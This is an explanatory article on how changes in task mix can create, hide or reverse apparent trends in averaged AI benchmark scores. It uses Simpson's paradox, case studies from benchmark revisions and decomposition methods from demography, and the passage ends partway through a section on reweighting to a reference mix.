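# Task mix and averaged benchmark scores: how to tell whether a trend is real

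## How an averaged score depends on its task mix

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each item has its own score, usually one for success and zero for failure. Most benchmarks contain several kinds of items, called categories. A mathematics benchmark may combine algebra with geometry, and a programming benchmark may combine writing new code with repairing broken code. The task mix is the share of each category among the items used to compute a score. Developers usually publish one averaged score for the whole benchmark, and readers compare it across models and years.

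An averaged score changes when models get better or worse at the tasks. It also changes when the task mix does, for instance because maintainers add or drop items or give newer models a different selection. A larger share of easy items raises the average even if no model improves, and can raise it even if performance on every kind of task declines. Anyone who wants to read a trend in scores as a trend in ability therefore has to know how the mix affects the average.

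### The averaged score as a weighted sum

Number the categories from 1 to K. Let aₖ be the score in category k, meaning the percentage of its items that the model gets right, and let wₖ be the category weight, the share of the averaged score that category k determines. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to one. The averaged score S is

S = Σ wₖaₖ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

with the sum running over all K categories. If every item counts equally, the weight of a category is its number of items divided by the number of items in the benchmark.

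Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write a benchmark score in this same form and illustrate the danger with a biology test that covers microbiology, animal biology and plant biology. If one subject dominates the test and a model does well only in that subject, the average suggests a broad competence in biology that the model lacks. In an invented example, a model that answers 90% of the microbiology questions correctly and 30% of the others would score 78% if microbiology made up 80% of the test, but 50% if each subject made up a third.

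The mixes of real benchmarks with similar purposes differ about this much. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a classification of benchmark questions by subject. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, a site where users ask chatbots their own questions, but more than half of those in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 76.1% of MMLU's Korean counterpart. A model that scores lower on the Korean exam than on the English one may be weaker in Korean or weaker in science, and the two averages alone are not enough to tell which. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* sensibly concludes that a score measures performance on one specific mixture.

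### Averaging over items and over categories

There are two common ways to weight an averaged score. Suppose a test has 90 algebra questions and 10 geometry questions, and a model gets 80% of the algebra and 40% of the geometry right. The average over items, or micro-average, is the share of all questions answered correctly, which is 72 plus 4 out of 100, or 76%. The average over categories, or macro-average, is the mean of the two category scores, which is 60%. The same answers produce different scores because the item average weights algebra at 0.9 and geometry at 0.1, while the category average weights each at 0.5.

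*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares the two averages in general form, with the item average as a ratio of sums and the category average as a mean of ratios. The paper is about training language models, but the same algebra applies to benchmark scores. The two averages agree if all categories have the same number of items or if the model has the same score in all of them. Otherwise, the item average is higher when the model tends to do better in the larger categories and lower when it tends to do better in the smaller ones.

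Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta, shows the gap changing sign within one family. Meta lists category averages on MMLU in its model card, and its evaluation notes, *eval details*, add the item averages for the same models before post-training:

| Llama 3.1 model (parameters) | Category average | Item average | Item minus category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 66.7 | 65.6 | −1.1 |
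| 70 billion | 79.3 | 79.0 | −0.3 |
| 405 billion | 85.2 | 85.4 | +0.2 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the score rises 18.5 points when averaged by category and 19.8 points when averaged by item. The 1.3-point difference is too small to change anyone's conclusion about the models, but it comes from the choice of weights.

Other benchmarks show somewhat larger effects. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) grades each answer against a set of assertions and weights every assertion equally in its headline score, so queries with more assertions count for more. Weighting queries equally instead raises all three models' scores by roughly 3 points, because models tend to answer the shorter queries more accurately, but it doesn't change the ranking. *TasteBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the sensory properties of foods, using pairs of products from the same category. Its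 24 categories range from 5 products, which form 10 pairs, to 18 products, which form 153. Under item averaging, the largest category can therefore carry about fifteen times the weight of the smallest, with fewer than four times as many products. Weighting categories equally leaves the best of the twelve models in first place but changes the order of some of the others, and the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.881.

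The convention behind a published score often depends on software defaults. The *groups and benchmarks* documentation page for lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source testing tool, describes a single setting that switches between the two, with item averaging as the default. Developers also set weights deliberately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an overall score that first averages a model's results within categories such as instruction-following or safety, and then averages the categories with equal weight. Under that rule, a test in a category of two counts five times as much as a test in a category of ten. The developers compared model variants by this score and used it as a target for improvement, so the grouping of tests into categories also shaped the target.

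If categories are weighted by their number of items, their weights can change over time as items are added or removed. Equal category weights stay the same as long as the list of categories does, although the mix within a category can still change unnoticed.

### Two falling scores and a rising average

Suppose a benchmark has easy and hard tasks, and the easy ones make up 30% of the set on one date and 70% on a later date. Between the two dates, performance declines on both kinds.

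| | Share of items, first date | Score, first date | Share of items, second date | Score, second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 30% | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| Hard tasks | 70% | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| All tasks | 100% | 52.0% | 100% | 65.4% |

The formula gives S = 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 24 + 28 = 52.0 at the first date and S = 0.7 × 78 + 0.3 × 36 = 54.6 + 10.8 = 65.4 at the second. If each test has 1,000 tasks, the first model solves 240 easy and 280 hard tasks, for a total of 520, and the second solves 546 easy and 108 hard tasks, for a total of 654. The second model solved more tasks because it was given 400 more easy ones, even though it scored two points lower on easy tasks and four points lower on hard ones. The change in mix outweighed these drops because both models solve easy tasks far more often than hard ones. An analyst can split the 13.4-point rise into a part due to the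 scores and a part due to the mix.

A much smaller change in the mix would also have turned the decline into an apparent gain. If a share q of the tasks is easy, the second date's scores average 36 + 42q, which exceeds the original 52% once q is above about 0.381. Moving from 30% easy tasks to 39% would have been enough. Weighting the two categories equally shows a fall, from 60% at the first date to 57% at the second.

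This is a case of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that "emerges, disappears or reverses" when one divides the population into subpopulations. Here the two variables are the date and success on an item, and the subpopulations are the easy and the hard tasks. The later date is associated with more success in the whole set, but with less success within both the easy and the hard tasks.

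Udny Yule described associations of this kind in 1903, a few years after Karl Pearson, and Edward Simpson's 1951 paper gave the phenomenon its name. All three reported associations that disappear, as Pearl (2013) recounts in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*. Cohen and Nagel first noted a full reversal of sign in 1934, and Colin Blyth called it a paradox in 1972.

Definitions of Simpson's paradox differ in how they treat scores that stay level. For two categories and two dates, Blyth's definition, as restated by Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) in *Simpson's Paradox*, requires the average to rise while neither category score does. Their own definition requires both category scores to change in the same direction while the average moves the other way or stays level. With two categories there are 27 possible patterns, since each category score and the average can rise, fall or stay the same,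 and they prove that data can produce every one. Below, "reversal" means that every category score moves one way and the average moves the other.

### When a reversal can happen

With identical weights at both dates, an average cannot rise if every category falls. Write a′ₖ for the score in category k at the second date and S′ for the new average. If the weights are the same, then

S′ − S = Σ wₖ(a′ₖ − aₖ).

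Every bracket is negative, no weight is negative, and at least one weight is positive, so the sum is negative. The change in the average is also a weighted average of the within-category changes, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. In the example, any fixed mix, from all easy to all hard, gives a fall of between 2 and 4 points. Pearl states a causal version of the same result. If an action makes an outcome more likely in each subpopulation and doesn't change the subpopulations' relative sizes, it must make the outcome more likely in the population as a whole.

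A reversal therefore requires the weights to change in a particular direction. If two categories both get worse, the average can rise only if the category that gains weight has the higher score at both dates. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that two related conditions are necessary. The category scores must differ from each other at each date, and at least one category must change in size between the dates. A change in size is not sufficient. If maintainers double the number of items in every category, each category's share stays the same and no reversal can occur.

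Readers who have category scores but don't know the task mix can still check whether the average could have risen while every category fell. An averaged score always lies between the lowest and highest category scores, so such a rise is possible only if the highest category score at the second date is above the lowest at the first. In the worked example, these scores are 78% and 40%, so a rise was possible. Had the scores gone from 80% and 75% down to 60% and 50%, no mix could have produced a rise, because the first average would be at least 75% and the second at most 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 1991 result by the statistician Yashaswini Mittal, notes that the converse also holds. If the ranges of category scores at the two dates overlap, some choice of category sizes produces a reversal. In a benchmark, this happens when nearly all the weight is on the worst category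 at the first date and on the best category at the second.

It is harder to say how often this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2009 simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which the estimated probability of a reversal in randomly generated tables was at most 3%, but it also expresses doubt about how much that result means for real data. The doubt applies with some force to benchmarks, because when maintainers retire tasks that are too easy for models, the change in the mix depends on the scores and is not random.

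A reversal can also come and go as data accumulate. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay construct an endless sequence of tables, each adding data to the one before, in which the combined result alternates between agreeing with the parts and reversing them. The construction is artificial, but it shows that making a benchmark larger does not guarantee that the problem will go away.

### Trends created and trends hidden

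Full reversal is the most striking effect of a changing mix. There are milder ones, which are easier to miss.

A change in the task mix can create a trend in the average even when the score in each category stays the same. If scores are 80% on easy tasks and 40% on hard tasks at both dates, and the share of easy tasks again rises from 30% to 70%, the average rises 16 points, from 52% to 68%.

Yule, in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, showed the same effect with an imaginary trait that half of all fathers and sons have, but only 10% of mothers and daughters. He assumed no inheritance, so a son whose father has the trait is no likelier to have it than any other son, and the same holds for daughters and their mothers. When father–son and mother–daughter records are pooled in equal numbers, about 43% of the offspring of parents with the trait also have it, against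 30% of all offspring. The trait seems strongly inherited in the pooled record because parents with the trait are mostly fathers, and their children in these records are sons, who have the trait more often than daughters.

If a disease kills women more often than men, testing an antitoxin mostly on men will make it look like a cure even if it has no effect. Yule therefore advised giving it to the same proportion of patients of each sex. The treated and untreated groups then have the same mix of men and women, just as two averaged scores with identical weights have the same mix of tasks.

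A change in the task mix can also hide a trend. Suppose scores rise from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 40% to 50% on hard ones, while the share of easy tasks drops from 50% to 25%. The average was 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60% and is now 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60%. A plot of the averages would be flat, and a reader might well conclude that progress had stopped.

Simpson's own example has this form. In his data, 50% of treated patients recover, and so do 50% of untreated patients. But among men, about 61% recover with the treatment and 57% without it, and among women, about 44% recover with it and 40% without. Men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, but they make up only 13 of the 40 treated patients, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated ones. In the combined figures, this difference happens to cancel the treatment's benefit exactly. Whether to use the combined or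 the separate figures depends on the question and on what produced the mix.

A shift in task mix can also exaggerate a change when the average and every category move in the same direction. If the easy share in the worked example had gone from 70% to 30%, with the same small declines in both categories, the average would have dropped 19.4 points, from 68.0% to 48.6%, although no category lost more than 4. Checking only the direction of each category would miss this exaggeration. Good and Mittal gave the name "amalgamation paradox" to the general case, in which the overall change is larger or smaller than the change in every part.

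### Men's earnings in the United States

Changing weights have the same effect on statistics outside testing. The Brookings commentary *When average isn't good enough* reports that inflation-adjusted median earnings for American men aged 25 to 44 fell from $34,000 to $33,000 between 1982 and 2013. Yet the median did not fall for any listed group. It rose by more than $3,000 for white men, by just under $1,000 for Black men and by $10,000 for the remaining group, who were mostly Asian, and it stayed flat for Hispanic men.

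According to Brookings, the discrepancy arose because groups with lower earnings had become a larger share of the population. Because the line for Hispanic men is flat, the case falls just outside the strict definition of a reversal, but it fits Blyth's definition with the directions swapped.

These figures are medians, but the formula for the averaged score applies to means. If each group's share stays constant and every group's mean rises, the overall mean must rise. The overall median, however, can fall even with constant shares and rising group medians, because a group's median doesn't determine how many of its members earn less than the overall median. This could happen if, for example, many men somewhat above the overall median dropped below it. The change in composition is still a very plausible explanation, but the medians alone do not prove it.

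Brookings gives a second example, in which the numbers are true means. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a nationally representative US exam, the average mathematics score of 17-year-olds fell by one point between 1992 and 2012, even though the averages of white, Black and Hispanic students all rose slightly. Over the same period, white students went from 75% to 57% of the total, and Hispanic students from 7% to 22%. Because Black and Hispanic students had lower average scores than white students at the time, the shift in shares lowered the national average by slightly more than the gains within the groups raised it.

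## How task mixes change in AI benchmarks and how far scores move

People usually change the task mix in AI benchmarks on purpose, whereas the mix of students behind the national exam averages changed slowly and without anyone running the exam planning it. There are often good reasons for the change: a test has become too easy, its questions have leaked into training data, or some models can't read images. The change still moves the averaged score, and a chart that joins scores from different dates may not show that the mix changed.

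### New versions of an index

An index combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes one called the Intelligence Index and revises it often. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. Scores fell because the tests were harder, not because any model had become worse. The company had brought in the harder tests because the old ones no longer separated the best models.

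In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1. It upgraded three tests, dropped a fourth that had become too easy, and moved weight toward agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. The three upgraded tests, all agentic, determine half of the score in that version. A table of version 4.0 scores from two weeks earlier survives in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, so readers can compare the same models under both versions:

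| Model | Version 4.0 (May 31) | Version 4.1 (June 16) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |

The order is the same, but Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4 points to 10. Comparing Gemini's May score of 57 with Opus's June score of 56 would wrongly put Gemini ahead.

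These drops reflect more than the change in task mix. Version 4.1 also put the most heavily weighted test on a new rating scale, gave it a new panel of AI judges and let models take 250 turns per task instead of 100. The overall scores alone don't show how much of each drop came from these changes and how much came from the new weights.

The index has kept changing. In September, Artificial Analysis added two tests, dropped another and gave more weight to tests with private questions. By November, its methodology page described version 5.0.1, with nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Five of the nine were not in the June version, and the other four appear as new versions or subsets. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes a dated copy of the scores, warns that differences between versions may reflect changes in the suite as well as in the models. The company applies each new version to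 the models on its site, so a fair comparison can use its current table but not a trend line pieced together from old announcements.

Makers of other measures face the same pressure. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, added longer tasks to the suite it uses to measure its time-horizon trend, as its *Progress Report* (2026) notes.

### Models that took different parts of a test

Even a single table of results can contain more than one task mix. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 astronomy olympiad questions, 204 with text alone and 96 with an image. Models that could receive images in the test setup answered all 300, and the rest answered only the 204 text questions. An AI grader gave each answer full, half or no credit.

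GPT-5.5 averaged 67.0% on the full set, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 68.1% on only the text questions. On the 204 text questions that both models answered, GPT-5.5 scored higher, 70.8% to 68.1%. Its full-set average is lower because 32% of that set is image questions, on which it scored 58.9% (0.68 × 70.8 + 0.32 × 58.9 = 67.0).

Lama and colleagues warn against comparing the two settings directly, and they also report scores on the shared questions. The two models' confidence intervals overlap on those questions, so GPT-5.5 may not be better. The effect of the image questions is clearer, since including them lowers the scores of both GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Gemma 4 31B by 3.8 points. If newer models are more likely to accept images, a chart of such scores over time would understate progress, because the newer models would face a harder mix of questions.

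### Questions that maintainers replace

Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly so that models can't have seen them in training. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that replaces a sixth of its questions on average in each update, and the whole set in about six months. Updates mainly retire the oldest tasks and the currently easiest ones. Retiring the easiest tasks makes the test harder over time by design.

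Their first update added 90 questions, including a new task of 50 spatial puzzles, and their second replaced 132 mathematics questions. Mean and median scores for the models that were on the leaderboard throughout fell by about 1.2% from the original questions to the latest set, and because the models were the same, the drop comes from the test. The models' ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.997 between successive versions.

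A drop of 1.2% is small, but so are many differences that people read as progress. On the same version of LiveBench, the June and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.2 and 58.5. If the October release had been tested only on a refreshed set, the harder questions could have turned its gain into a loss. At the pace of the first two updates, twelve more would lower an unchanged model's score by about 7%, though two updates are little evidence for such a projection.

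Equal category weights do not fully prevent this kind of shift. LiveBench averages the questions within each task, then the tasks within each of six categories, then the categories. When LiveBench added the spatial puzzles, reasoning still made up a sixth of the score, but each of the two older reasoning tasks fell from half of the category to a third, or from one twelfth of the total to one eighteenth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes each LiveBench release as a fixed set of tasks with fixed grading rules, so scores within a release can be compared like for like.

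LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, has also changed its mix as it has grown. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) labels each problem with its contest date and difficulty, and users can score models on any time window. The 2024 paper counts 511 problems by difficulty. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of 66 models on 1,055 problems and reported the success rate at each difficulty level, pooled over all the models.

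| Difficulty | Problems in 2024 | Problems in 2026 panel | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 182 (35.6%) | 322 (30.5%) | 83% |
| Medium | 206 (40.3%) | 383 (36.3%) | 45% |
| Hard | 123 (24.1%) | 350 (33.2%) | 18% |

A model with these success rates would average 52.0% on the 2024 mix and 47.6% on the later one, a drop of 4.4 points without getting worse at anything. The gap between old and new problems is wider. If the larger collection contains the smaller one, 42% of the 544 added problems are hard, and the same model would average 43.5% on them. The calculation assumes that problems with the same label have stayed equally difficult, which contest organizers don't guarantee.

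### Tasks that people choose

In some studies, participants supply the tasks, and their choices can change as AI improves. METR (2026) had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers who had returned from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. The confidence intervals for both of these later estimates include zero.

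The tasks changed between the two experiments. In the second, 30% to 50% of developers said they were leaving out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Random assignment allows a fair comparison among the tasks developers submit, at least if they finish them, but it can't account for the tasks they leave out. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks its newer estimates are likely too low. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, some developers declined to take part, and some took on different kinds of work because they had AI agents to help.

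The effect of the missing tasks is hard to estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, raises the overall speedup from 6% to about 20% by adjusting for tasks and developers that dropped out. The adjustment uses values chosen to favor a high speedup, so the 20% shows how large the selection effect might be and is not a best guess.

One remedy METR lists is to give developers a fixed task to do with or without AI. That would keep the task mix constant, but the study would cover work the developers did not choose. Users write the questions in Chatbot Arena, so its mix could shift in a similar way if people bring harder problems to better chatbots.

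### False trends with other causes

In the formula S = Σ wₖaₖ, a change in the task mix changes the weights wₖ. Several other problems can produce a misleading trend by changing the category scores aₖ. Holding the weights constant removes the mix effect but does not correct these other problems.

Contamination is one of them. A contaminated model saw the test items during training and may have memorized the answers. Contest dates can help detect this, because a model can't have trained on the solution to a problem that did not yet exist. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses LiveCodeBench problems from before and after a 2024 cutoff to compare models whose training data end at that cutoff with control models whose data end in 2025. It also repeats the comparison within difficulty levels. That check matters because a model's score can fall on newer problems just from more of them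 being hard. In the calculation above, a model with no contamination would score 8.5 points lower on the added problems than on the original ones.

Researchers usually address contamination by testing each model only on problems newer than its training data. This can also introduce a mix effect, because later models get later problems and the difficulty mix changes along the trend line.

Developers can also train a model on the kind of task in a benchmark without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 base models, which have had no separate training as chat assistants. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older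 ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, the gap shrank to about half a point on both tests.

The task mix did not change, because the questions and their weights were the same before and after the extra training. The newer models had apparently been trained more on this kind of task. Their higher scores reflect a real skill but are poor evidence that developers had learned to get more general ability from the same amount of computation.

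Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on two sets of questions, ARC and HellaSwag, in two formats. In the standard format, a model's answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead. They had a large lead when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU. An analyst who switched formats partway through a trend line could therefore find progress that neither format shows when used throughout.

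Software matters most for agentic tasks. A model works on these through a harness, a program that gives it tools and passes back the results. Meng and colleagues point out that researchers nearly always run newer models with newer harnesses, so one can't tell from the data which of the two caused a gain. They chose LiveCodeBench partly because models write code for it directly, without a harness. Grading software can also move scores. When Artificial Analysis switched to a more capable grading model in August 2026, most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7.

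Whether a score change counts as a mix effect or a change within a category depends on how finely the analyst divides the tasks. When LiveBench's maintainers replace easy mathematics questions with hard ones, the mathematics score drops but the category's weight stays at one sixth. An analyst using six categories would see a decline in mathematics, while one who also divided mathematics by difficulty would see a change in the mix.

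### How far the mix moves scores and rankings

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* measures the size of the effect with BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in 10 languages. A language model labels each item by subject, skill and cultural focus. It assigns the right subject about 87% of the time, so the subject categories include some mislabeled items.

The experiment used 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It drew test sets of 1,000 items 100 times under four sampling schemes. One scheme drew items at random, one balanced them by subject, and the other two copied the subject mixes of Chatbot Arena and MixEval. MixEval is a general benchmark in which more than half the questions concern the humanities and social science.

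*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that a model's accuracy varied across schemes by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 points in Korean. For the most affected models, the ranges were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. Chance in a single draw can move a score on 1,000 items by a point or two, but repeating the draw 100 times should remove most of that variation.

These numbers are modest because moving weight from one category to another changes the average only by the amount of weight moved times the difference between the two category scores. The share of humanities and social science questions is about 25 percentage points higher in MixEval than in Chatbot Arena, and the subject mixes of the English and Korean versions of MMLU differ by at least as much. If 25 percentage points of weight move between subjects whose scores differ by 14 points, the average changes by 3.5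 points.

Shifts in difficulty can distort an average more, because scores on easy and hard items are further apart. On LiveCodeBench, the pooled success rates on easy and hard problems differ by 65 points, so moving 10% of the total weight from easy to hard problems lowers the average by 6.5 points.

Rankings are less stable than scores because a small shift can swap two models that are close together. On BenchHub's English items, 31 of the 105 pairs among 15 models (29.5%) change order between Science and Art & Sports. Models with similar averages can also have different strengths. Among pairs whose overall scores are within 5 points, the median difference is 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points within subjects.

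Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) had made a similar point five years earlier in *The Benchmark Lottery*, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They ranked about 55 models by their average score on each of the 70 possible choices of four tasks. Six models came first in at least one ranking, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three or the top five. Leaving out half the tasks is a drastic change, equivalent to setting four weights to zero and doubling the rest. But many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so their scores were probably close, in which case even a mild change would have reordered some of them.

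In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) give reasons to doubt that better benchmark design could remove this fragility. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the ranking of models differs between its tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones. They then measured how far the overall ranking could change if they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones.

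Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones changes the task's weight in the average. Suppose a share α of a task's items keep their correct answers, and a model originally scored s on the task. Its new score is αs + (1 − α)p, where p is the score expected on items with random answers. The second term is the same for every model, so the ranking depends only on each model's sum of task scores weighted by each task's α. Zhang and Hardt were in effect searching for the weights that would change the ranking most.

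Across the benchmarks studied, the more diverse ones were less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and instability. The worst weights found reversed the order of 12% of model pairs in SuperGLUE, which has a diversity of 0.13, and 54% in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has a diversity of 0.82. A benchmark made of copies of one task would be perfectly stable, because no weighting could change its ranking, but it would measure only one thing.

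The search allowed some tasks to count a hundred or more times as much as others, and no ordinary revision comes close to that. The 54% is therefore best read as a measure of how much the tasks disagree, not as a prediction of what would happen in a new version of the leaderboard.

Zhang and Hardt also studied benchmarks that score a model by how often it beats other models. A model's score on these can change when the set of other models changes. In one of their examples, two models are tied with ten wins each across nine tasks. A new model is then added that loses to one of them on all nine tasks and to the other on only six, which breaks the tie even though neither model has changed. A win rate plotted over time therefore depends on which models are compared as well as on the tasks.

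### From one date to a trend

BenchHub, *The Benchmark Lottery* and Zhang and Hardt all compare models at a single point in time. They show that a score depends on the task mix, but a trend is a difference between scores, so much of that dependence can cancel. If a mix lowers both a new model's score and its predecessor's by 3 points, the measured improvement doesn't change. When the mix stays constant, BenchHub's 3.39 points are no reason to doubt that a trend is real.

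They matter when the task mix changes between the dates being compared. A change of subjects like the ones in BenchHub might then add or remove a few points, which is enough to reverse the order of two successive releases but would hardly affect a rise of 40 points over several years. Changes in difficulty, or a complete overhaul like those of the Intelligence Index, can shift scores by 10 points or more and deserve more suspicion.

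Changes in the task mix bias a trend more when they keep going in the same direction. Random changes make the trend line noisier without tilting it much. If maintainers keep retiring the easiest tasks, each update pushes scores down and the trend understates progress. METR's missing tasks probably biased its speedup estimate downward too. The opposite bias is just as possible in principle, for example if the makers of an index keep moving weight toward tasks that models already do best on.

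Benchmark scores mostly rise together over time, even when models rank differently in different categories. Two models can swap places between Science and Art & Sports while both beat their predecessors in both subjects. But when categories improve at different speeds, the average gain depends on the weights chosen, even if those weights stay constant. If scores rise by 10 points in one category and by 30 in another, weights of 70% and 30% give an average gain of 16 points, and the opposite weights give 24.

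## Separating a change in performance from a change in the mix

An analyst who knows the category scores and weights at two dates can work out how much of a change in the average came from the scores and how much from the weights. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the average rose 13.4 points although both scores fell, because the easy share grew from 30% to 70%. The usual method comes from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. Keiding and Clayton (2014) recount in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* that she proposed it in 1955 to compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

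### The two-part split

One can picture each category's contribution to the average as a rectangle, with the weight wₖ as its width and the score aₖ as its height. A prime marks the values at the second date, so the change in area is

w′ₖa′ₖ − wₖaₖ = ½(wₖ + w′ₖ)(a′ₖ − aₖ) + ½(aₖ + a′ₖ)(w′ₖ − wₖ).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the terms wₖa′ₖ and w′ₖaₖ cancel. Adding up all the categories gives the change in the average:

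S′ − S = Σ ½(wₖ + w′ₖ)(a′ₖ − aₖ) + Σ ½(aₖ + a′ₖ)(w′ₖ − wₖ).

The first sum, the within-category part, multiplies each category's change in score by its average weight. The second sum, the mix effect, multiplies each category's change in weight by its average score.

| | Average weight | Change in score | Within-category part | Average score | Change in weight | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
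| Easy tasks | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 79 | +0.4 | +31.6 |
| Hard tasks | 0.5 | −4 | −2.0 | 38 | −0.4 | −15.2 |
| Total | | | −3.0 | | | +16.4 |

Lower scores took 3.0 points off the average and the new mix added 16.4, for a total of +13.4.

Dropping hard tasks raises the average, yet their entry in the mix column is −15.2, so the column's two entries mean little on their own. Because the changes in weight add up to zero, subtracting the same number from every score leaves the column's total unchanged. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) describes how economists do this when they split changes in productivity, with firms in place of categories and market shares in place of weights. One common choice is to subtract the mean of the two overall averages, here 58.7. The easy tasks then contribute 0.4 × 20.3 = 8.1 points and the hard tasks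 −0.4 × −20.7 = 8.3, so adding easy tasks and removing hard ones raised the average by about the same amount.

### Why the answer depends on the base

An analyst could also use the weights from only one date for the within-category part. The mix effect must then use the scores from the other date, or the parts won't add up to the total change.

| Weights for the within-category part | Within-category part | Mix effect | Total |
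|---|---|---|---|
| First date | −3.4 | +16.8 | +13.4 |
| Average of the two dates | −3.0 | +16.4 | +13.4 |
| Second date | −2.6 | +16.0 | +13.4 |

With the old weights, the within-category part compares the two models on the first date's test, where the older model scored 52.0% and the newer one would score 48.6%, a drop of 3.4 points. With the new weights, it compares them on the second date's test, where the older model would score 68.0% and the newer one scored 65.4%, a drop of 2.6 points. Both comparisons are correct. The second drop is smaller because the second test has more easy tasks, where scores fell less.

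The 0.8-point difference comes from the corners of the rectangles. When both sides of a rectangle change, its area changes by a strip along each side and a corner where the two changes overlap. Across the categories, the corners add up to Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ)(a′ₖ − aₖ), which is 0.4 × (−2) + (−0.4) × (−4) = +0.8. The old-weight version counts this interaction as part of the mix effect, the new-weight version counts it as a within-category change, and Kitagawa's version splits it equally between the two.

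*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) treats such splits as applications of the product rule and finds the same algebra in evolutionary theory and thermodynamics. In calculus, the corner (the product of the two changes) disappears because the changes are infinitely small. The midpoint version is exact if scores and weights both moved in a straight line and at the same pace between the two dates. Benchmarks rarely change like that, since maintainers usually replace the mix in a single step, so the midpoint is better understood as a convention for when there is no reason to prefer either test.

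Some researchers report the interaction separately. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, rated 9.4 million US job postings by how much of the work generative AI could speed up. The average rating was below its 2021 level from the third quarter of 2023 onward. They attribute 52% of that decline to a shift in hiring toward less exposed jobs, 39.5% to changes in the tasks within the same kinds of job, and 8.5% to the interaction. They reached the same conclusions with the midpoint split. A three-part split still depends on which date is the base. In the easy/hard example, it gives −3.4, +16.0 and +0.8 with the first date as the base, and −2.6, +16.8 and −0.8 with the second.

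The midpoint split has another drawback when there are more than two dates. Suppose the easy share goes from 30% to 70% and back to 30%. Hard tasks score 40% throughout, while easy tasks score 80% at the first two dates and 90% at the third. The average rises from 52% at the first date to 55% at the third, and because the mix is the same at both dates, the whole 3-point gain is within-category. But adding the splits for the two steps gives +5 points within categories and −2 from the mix. The easy-task score rose during a step in which the average easy share was 50%, so the sum weights that rise at 50% instead of 30%. Using one set of weights throughout is simpler for a trend line.

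### Reweighting to a reference mix

A reference mix is a fixed set of category weights rₖ, adding up to one, that the analyst applies at every date. The reweighted score is

R = Σ rₖaₖ.

Since the weights never change, any change in R comes from changes within the categories.

In 1844 the actuary Neison objected to comparing the health of English districts by average age at death, because their populations differed in age. He calculated what a district's average age at death would have been if its population had the same age distribution as the capital's. Demographers call this method direct standardisation.

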